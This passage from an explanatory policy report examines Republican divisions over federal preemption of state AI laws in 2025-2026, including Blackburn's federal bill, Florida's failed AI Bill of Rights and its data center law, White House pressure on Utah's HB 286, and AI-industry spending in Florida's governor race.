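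These categories do not include state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Yet Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist who backs the bill, presented it as carrying out Trump's policy of ending both such mandates and the "50-state patchwork". Under the bill, a company would still have to follow many state AI laws and would take on a long list of new federal duties. Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, similarly warned businesses not to expect lower compliance costs from the December outline.

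Blackburn's draft is largely consistent with her 2025 demand for federal protections before preemption, because it combines the two. The clearest example is the replica provision, which could displace laws like the ELVIS Act, which she had fought to save from Cruz, but would replace them with a federal right. The draft includes safeguards for minors' data, but none of the 17 titles in her office's summary is the general online privacy law she had also demanded.

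Her language did change. In July 2025 she praised states for "standing in the gap" and treated their different approaches as useful experiments. By December she was blaming "the patchwork of state laws" for hindering innovation, as Sacks does. She still rejected "AI amnesty", but now credited Trump with rejecting it too.

Blackburn still disagreed with the White House. Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*, described her child safety rules as a floor and those in the White House framework as a ceiling. Blackburn said that Trump had personally asked her to write the bill, but Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* interpreted the framework, released two days after her draft, as an attempt to counter it. She was willing to bargain over most of her text, but not over the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety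 Act, with its duty of care, or the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors. House Republicans had already removed the duty of care from their version of the Kids Online Safety Act and strengthened its preemption.

Blackburn will soon have to pursue this from outside Congress. On November 3, 2026, she won the race for governor of Tennessee by 2.5 points, the closest margin in 130 years (Davis, 2026, *Tennessee elects first female governor*). She fell short of a majority because a conservative independent took about 10% of the vote. *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (Bacallao, 2026) reported that she campaigned on national issues such as opposing China. Nothing suggests that AI preemption decided the result. She plans to stay in the Senate until she takes office, which will let her choose her own interim replacement.

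### Attorneys general and state legislators

State attorneys general have a practical reason to oppose preemption because they enforce the laws it would remove. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of them wrote to Congress through their national association to oppose the moratorium. They listed state laws against explicit AI images, deceptive deepfakes and the use of algorithms to set rents, and argued that states had acted because the federal government had not. Blackburn counted 37 attorneys general who had spoken out before the Senate vote.

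Thirty-six attorneys general signed a second bipartisan letter on November 25, this one against putting a moratorium in the defense bill. Democrats held the office in fewer than half of the states, so several signers must have been Republicans. The signers warned of scams, of chatbots that feed users' delusions and of inappropriate conversations with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. Their main argument was that a state can respond to a new danger sooner than Congress can. About 280 state legislators took the same position in a letter of their own.

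Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin, a Republican, gave a more cautious version of the case to TIME in July 2025. He said he was sensitive to the worry about killing "the goose that laid the golden egg", but wanted to be sure that the goose "doesn't attack us" and that the egg was really gold. In other words, he accepts that bad regulation could destroy something valuable, but doesn't think the industry's promises are a good enough reason to give up the power to regulate it.

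Fewer Republicans joined when the opponent was a federal agency under Trump. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws, and that only two of them were Republicans. The two campaigns had different targets and perhaps different organizers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But they are consistent with the governors' letter, whose signers blamed Congress and praised the president.

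### Bannon and the social conservatives

Steve Bannon gave the opponents an audience among Trump's most loyal supporters. He devoted several segments of his *War Room* podcast to the subject and accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's base against him while they "line their pockets". He also told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president. Bannon presents Trump as the victim of bad advice, so listeners can oppose the policy without opposing Trump.

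Bannon does not defend state authority for its own sake. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Blackburn's office quoted him endorsing her bill because it would create "an enforceable federal standard". Davis endorsed the bill too, and Lennett credits him with the version of the "four Cs" that Blackburn uses: children, creators, conservatives and communities. Sacks's list has "censorship" instead of "conservatives".

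Social conservatives worry most about what AI will do to children and families. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, told TIME that the order could backfire with these voters and with working-class populists. He expected ordinary Americans to see AI's downsides long before its benefits, even if the economic gamble eventually succeeded. Wesley Hodges of the Heritage Foundation objected more narrowly that he knew of no precedent for such a sweeping ban on state laws "without a replacement standard", which leaves open whether he would accept a ban that included one.

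### Four opponents compared

| | Would a federal standard satisfy them? | Harms they stress | How openly they oppose Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis | Possibly, if it is "sensible" | Harm to children, censorship, misuse of likeness, data centers' demands | Criticizes White House plans directly, but often blames Congress and technology companies |
| Hawley | Yes, if it restrains companies, starting with chatbots for minors | Harm to children, job losses, use of copyrighted work, ties with China | Fights the policy in public while remaining an ally |
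| Blackburn | Yes, and she has drafted one | Harm to children, imitation of artists, bias against conservatives, energy costs | Presents her bill as Trump's own agenda |
| Sanders | Unclear; she has mainly asked Congress not to block state laws | Harm to children, explicit deepfakes, misuse of likeness and creative work | Opposed Congress's moratorium while praising Trump, and softened by December 2025 |

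These Republicans differ partly because they hold different offices. When Congress overrides a state law, a senator can write the federal replacement, but a governor has to trust Congress to write it. Blackburn will test this explanation when she becomes governor and has to decide how much of Tennessee's authority she would still give up for national rules.

Protecting children is the only concern all four share, so a federal bill that let states go further on child safety would remove much of their common ground and make its other terms matter more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Hawley and Blackburn have both asked for such federal controls. DeSantis might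 still reject the bill because Florida would lose the power to write its own rules.

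## What happened in Florida and other Republican states

DeSantis had argued that Florida could write its own AI laws and that Washington was unlikely to challenge them. The Republican-led Florida House refused to consider his main proposal, so no court tested his claim on that proposal. A narrower bill on data centers became law. In Utah, a Republican's AI bill died after the White House opposed it.

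### The Florida proposals and the federal exceptions

DeSantis announced both proposals on December 4, 2025. The Florida AI Bill of Rights covered chatbots, children, privacy and the use of a person's likeness. It would also ban AI therapy and government use of Chinese AI tools such as DeepSeek. The Washington Examiner reported that the companion proposal would stop utilities from charging customers extra to support data centers and deny taxpayer subsidies to the technology companies building them.

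State Senator Tom Leek, a Republican, sponsored the AI Bill of Rights as Senate Bill 482. The administration had promised exceptions for child safety, data centers and state procurement. These fit the companion proposal and some of the bill's provisions much better than they fit the bill's other provisions.

Parental control of chatbots has the best claim to protection. Under SB 482, a minor would have needed a parent's consent to open an account with a companion chatbot, a program designed to sustain what feels like a relationship with its user. Parents would also have received controls over the account. The bill would also have required chatbot operators to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour, that they were not talking to a human, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That rule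 covers adults too, so it is only partly about child safety. A short factual notice would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts give states some room to require such notices.

None of the exceptions covers the privacy provision, which would have barred AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information unless they removed identifying details or federal law allowed the disclosure. It would have protected users of every age, so Florida could not have defended all of it as child safety. But the administration's main complaint about state laws is that they change what chatbots tell people, and this provision would not have done that.

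The likeness provision, which would have banned the commercial use of an AI-generated image of a person without that person's consent, was more exposed to federal preemption. The order has no exception for such laws, and Sacks wanted the federal government to protect creators, one of his four Cs.

SB 482's limits on Chinese AI tools were fairly safe from federal preemption because they restricted government contracts with companies tied to "foreign countries of concern", and the order exempts state procurement. The bill would not have stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek.

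The order has a separate exception for data centers, which covers most of what Florida wanted to do about electricity costs and local control. But it lets the president's advisers propose general permitting reforms, so a special state permit for data centers would have been less protected from preemption than a rule about who pays for power.

DeSantis was therefore right about the child safety and data center measures he promoted most, at least if the administration kept its word. He had less reason for confidence about privacy, likeness and notices to adults. The Justice Department has so far intervened against laws in Colorado and Minnesota. It has not done so in Florida, but the AI Bill of Rights never became law, so the department could not have challenged it.

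### Why the AI Bill of Rights failed

Two Florida Senate committees approved the bill unanimously, and the full chamber passed it 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2025). The two opponents, Don Gaetz and Erin Grall, were Republicans. Grall thought the bill did too little for parents because it only let them opt their children out of AI teaching tools. She wanted schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child one.

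House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to take up the bill. "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI," he told reporters, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). He expected the White House to act "at the right time" to protect children. None of the four committees assigned to the House version held a hearing on it, and the Senate bill died when the session ended on March 13.

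The White House's role in this is uncertain. NBC News had reported in February that Sacks was lobbying against DeSantis's AI proposals, and the Washington Examiner wrote that the White House "reportedly intervened" to stop the bill in the House. Neither outlet described a written demand like the one Utah received. The Hill's *Florida GOP ramps up AI crackdown under DeSantis* (2026) called Perez a vocal critic of DeSantis and an ally of Trump, so he may have been willing to block the bill without prompting.

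Perez's feud with DeSantis cannot be the whole explanation, because the House passed the governor's data center bill in the same session. Perez's stated reason also has a weakness. When he deferred to Washington, Congress had passed nothing to replace the protections in SB 482, the administration had said that states could protect children, and the December 2025 order had not taken away his power to act.

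DeSantis tried again in a special session that began on April 28. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described the session beforehand as a test of his influence at home. The Senate passed a refiled version 37 to 1 on the first day, with Grall opposed. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reported that Perez had already indicated the House would not consider it, and the bill failed a second time.

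### The data center law

The data center bill, SB 484, passed the Senate 31 to 6 and the House 92 to 16. DeSantis signed it on May 7. It requires state regulators to make large data centers pay the full cost of their electricity service, including the new power lines and generation they need. It also preserves local governments' authority over where data centers go and creates a separate water permit for the largest ones. The Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) lists no ban on taxpayer subsidies, though DeSantis had also wanted one.

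Senators weakened the bill on the last day of the regular session by removing a ban on nondisclosure agreements between local governments and developers. The final law lets officials keep a proposed data center secret for up to 12 months, but they can no longer extend that period by another year. DeSantis called the measure both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step", according to *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (Turner, 2026).

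The industry still considered Florida unusually hostile. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said DeSantis wanted to make it "nearly impossible to build a data center in Florida", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026). Diorio contrasted him with the Trump administration, but DeSantis and the administration had fairly similar positions on electricity bills. Trump was promoting a pledge by technology companies to supply their own power, and the White House wanted to avoid straining local grids.

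That probably made SB 484 easier for Republicans to support than SB 482, the AI Bill of Rights. The federal exceptions covered both child safety and data centers, so they alone do not explain the different outcomes. But SB 482 would have set rules for how companies run their chatbots, while a law on electricity rates does not regulate the AI product itself.

### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida could still act against an AI company without a new statute. On June 1, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said Florida was the first state to sue the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT" while hiding serious risks, and that the chatbot gave children dangerous answers about self-harm and violence, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron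 Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

The suit gives some support to the preemption advocates who said Florida should enforce the laws it already had. But a lawsuit is slow and starts after the alleged harm, and the state has to prove its case. SB 482 would have required parental consent from the start, whether or not a company had misled anyone.

### Utah and the Republican legislators' letter

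The clearest case of White House pressure came in Utah. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in technology, sponsored HB 286, which would have required leading AI companies to publish plans for safety and child protection. A House committee backed it unanimously. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declaring the administration "categorically opposed" to the measure and calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

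The bill never passed. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported it, said the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. The memo may have ended the bill's chances, but the bill was already in some trouble. KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, reported that it had stalled in the House at the beginning of February, before the memo.

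The memo may also have discouraged Utah lawmakers from passing other AI bills. News From The States reported that a bill on companion chatbots was still advancing after the memo. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that lawmakers ended the session on March 6 without passing any of the several AI bills they had debated. The memo named only HB 286, so the others may have failed for unrelated reasons.

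The Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for AI rules that protect children, accused the White House of breaking its promise to spare child safety laws. HB 286 also regulated the general safety practices of leading developers, much as California's S.B. 53 does, and the administration could cite that in its defense. But Utah could have fixed the bill by dropping those parts and keeping the child-protection plans, and the memo contained no such suggestion.

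The White House's assurance that it never told a state it could not protect children is therefore true only in a narrow sense. The memo did not forbid Utah to do anything, and it opposed one bill, not every child safety law. But a Republican legislator who wanted to protect children could reasonably have read it as a warning.

More than 50 Republican state legislators protested in a letter to Trump on March 3. They came from 22 states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), and cited the exceptions in Trump's order. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they praised the administration's commitment to American leadership in AI but said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere to abandon their bills. Like the governors in 2025, they blamed other people for a policy Trump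 had endorsed. They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, organized the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026). The group's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. The signers may still be sincere, but more than 50 signatures from an organized campaign are weak evidence of what most Republican legislators think.

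The pressure continued after the letter. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had spoken to lawmakers in other Republican states to seek changes to their AI bills. One Republican legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be".

Some Republican states did pass AI laws. Indiana Governor Mike Braun signed a bill limiting the use of automated systems to process health claims without human review. Texas had enacted a broader law in 2025, which requires state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and restricts the collection of biometric data, such as fingerprints. The law's Republican sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, told Bloomberg Government that he was not especially worried about federal action because it targeted specific misuses instead of theoretical dangers.

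His distinction fits HB 286, which dealt partly with what advanced AI might do in the future. It fits Florida's bill less well, because Leek had based much of his case on parents' testimony about harm to their children. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he supported a national standard, but that "silencing states is not the answer". By April he was running for the Utah Senate on a pledge to tackle AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

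### The race to succeed DeSantis

DeSantis could not run for a third consecutive term in 2026. Trump endorsed Representative Byron Donalds for governor, and Donalds seemed friendlier to the AI industry than DeSantis. In February, Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light regulation, pledged $5 million to support Donalds. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In March, the committee moved $3 million of it to a Florida committee, which soon began buying television time, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026).

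On June 1, the day Florida sued OpenAI, Donalds said he had a "slight disagreement" with Trump on AI. "I think that the states do need to lead," he said, because getting good policy through Congress was so difficult. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that Donalds had also signaled support for DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights.

Public First Action, a rival committee that wants stricter AI oversight, then began spending on Donalds too. Its ad praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" on protecting children. Carson, whose other group organized the legislators' letter, helps lead the committee, and the AI company Anthropic has given it $40 million. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) reported that each side had spent more than $2 million on ads for Donalds by mid-August. Leading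 the Future's ads stressed Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI.

Both groups had some reason to claim Donalds. According to Insurance Journal, he had endorsed a light-touch federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires, but had also supported DeSantis's approach in public and in private. He could hold both views if he wanted federal rules for developers and state rules to protect children, though he had not said so. His break with Trump therefore doesn't show what AI legislation he would sign as governor, but it does show that a candidate with Trump's endorsement thought it safe, and perhaps useful, to defend state regulation in public.

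Donalds won the Republican primary on August 18 with about twice the vote share of his nearest rival, Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins, according to the Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds set for November faceoff with Democrat David Jolly* (2026). When the Associated Press called the general election on November 3, Donalds led Jolly by 50.1% to 48.7%. Trump had carried the state by 13.1 points two years earlier.

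Data centers were an issue in that race. Jolly proposed a one-year halt to new ones, while Donalds wanted to let local communities decide and make developers cover the utility costs. Property insurance, taxes and frustration with Trump also mattered, as Cameron and Commander (2026) reported in *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*. Voters had no clear choice on preemption, since Donalds had publicly sided with the states and Jolly wanted the state to restrict data centers even more. We can't infer from the result how many Floridians would have punished a candidate for supporting Trump's policy.

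Companies with an interest in data centers also spent heavily. NextEra Energy, which owns the state's largest electric utility and is trying to develop data centers in Florida, gave $1 million directly to Donalds and $6.25 million to the state Republican Party, according to *An election-eve look at some of the donors funding state campaigns* (Garcia, 2026). Utilities donate for many reasons, so not all of this money was related to AI.

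Garcia also found that the AI investors' Florida committee gave $275,000 in September to Republican legislative campaign funds and incoming leaders, including $50,000 for Sam Garrison, who was due to replace Perez as House speaker. This donation may matter more to the AI Bill of Rights than the millions spent on the governor's race, because it was the House that blocked the bill. If Donalds supports the bill in 2027, Garrison will have to decide whether the House keeps blocking it.

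### What Republican voters want

The most direct polling on preemption comes from the Institute for Family Studies, an interested party that used the results to argue for Blackburn's bill. Its *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* reported that Americans opposed preemption of state AI laws by 3 to 1 and that voters put protecting children ahead of the AI industry's growth by 9 to 1.

Both ratios describe voters in general, not Republicans. For Republicans, the institute relied on a survey of 6,200 voters that included extra respondents in five Republican states. It said Trump voters in those states were willing to switch to candidates who would protect children from AI and oppose "industry carveouts like preemption". But the article doesn't give the percentage who said so or the wording of the question. People told that Congress may block laws protecting children will probably answer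 differently from people told that companies face 50 conflicting sets of rules. The question also seems to have combined preemption with child safety and electricity costs, so it can't show how many votes preemption alone would move.

A University of North Florida poll released in March 2026 has no sponsor with such an obvious interest in the result. According to The Hill, 86% of likely midterm voters in Florida backed specific regulations on AI, although they split 48% to 48% on whether they supported AI itself. With 86% in favor, many Republicans must have agreed. But the poll did not cover which level of government should regulate AI, and a voter could want strict rules for chatbots and still prefer that Congress write them. The polls give Republican politicians good reason to support AI rules, but much less guidance on preemption.

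### DeSantis and 2028

Some Republicans think DeSantis took up AI to prepare another run for president. An unnamed Republican operative told the Washington Examiner that DeSantis was acting "for one reason and one reason alone", the 2028 election, and called his position "short-sighted". DeSantis's allies denied that he was making a political calculation, and his office sent the newspaper 15 of his posts about the dangers of AI and about favors for AI companies.

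Neither side offers much proof, since the operative was anonymous and plainly hostile, and a politician's posts cannot establish his motives. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, told Bloomberg Government that DeSantis might be trying to "create daylight" between himself and Trump, but that his policies were also popular with constituents worried about the cost of living. The issue would be useful to DeSantis in a primary against Vice President Vance, an early favorite for the nomination who has sided with Trump on AI.

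DeSantis gave little sign of wanting a wider break with Trump. He supported the president on immigration and helped his effort to redraw congressional districts, and the two men played golf together in early 2026 while they disagreed over AI. He may have limited the dispute to one popular issue out of political ambition, or because he was worried about chatbots and agreed with Trump about most other things.
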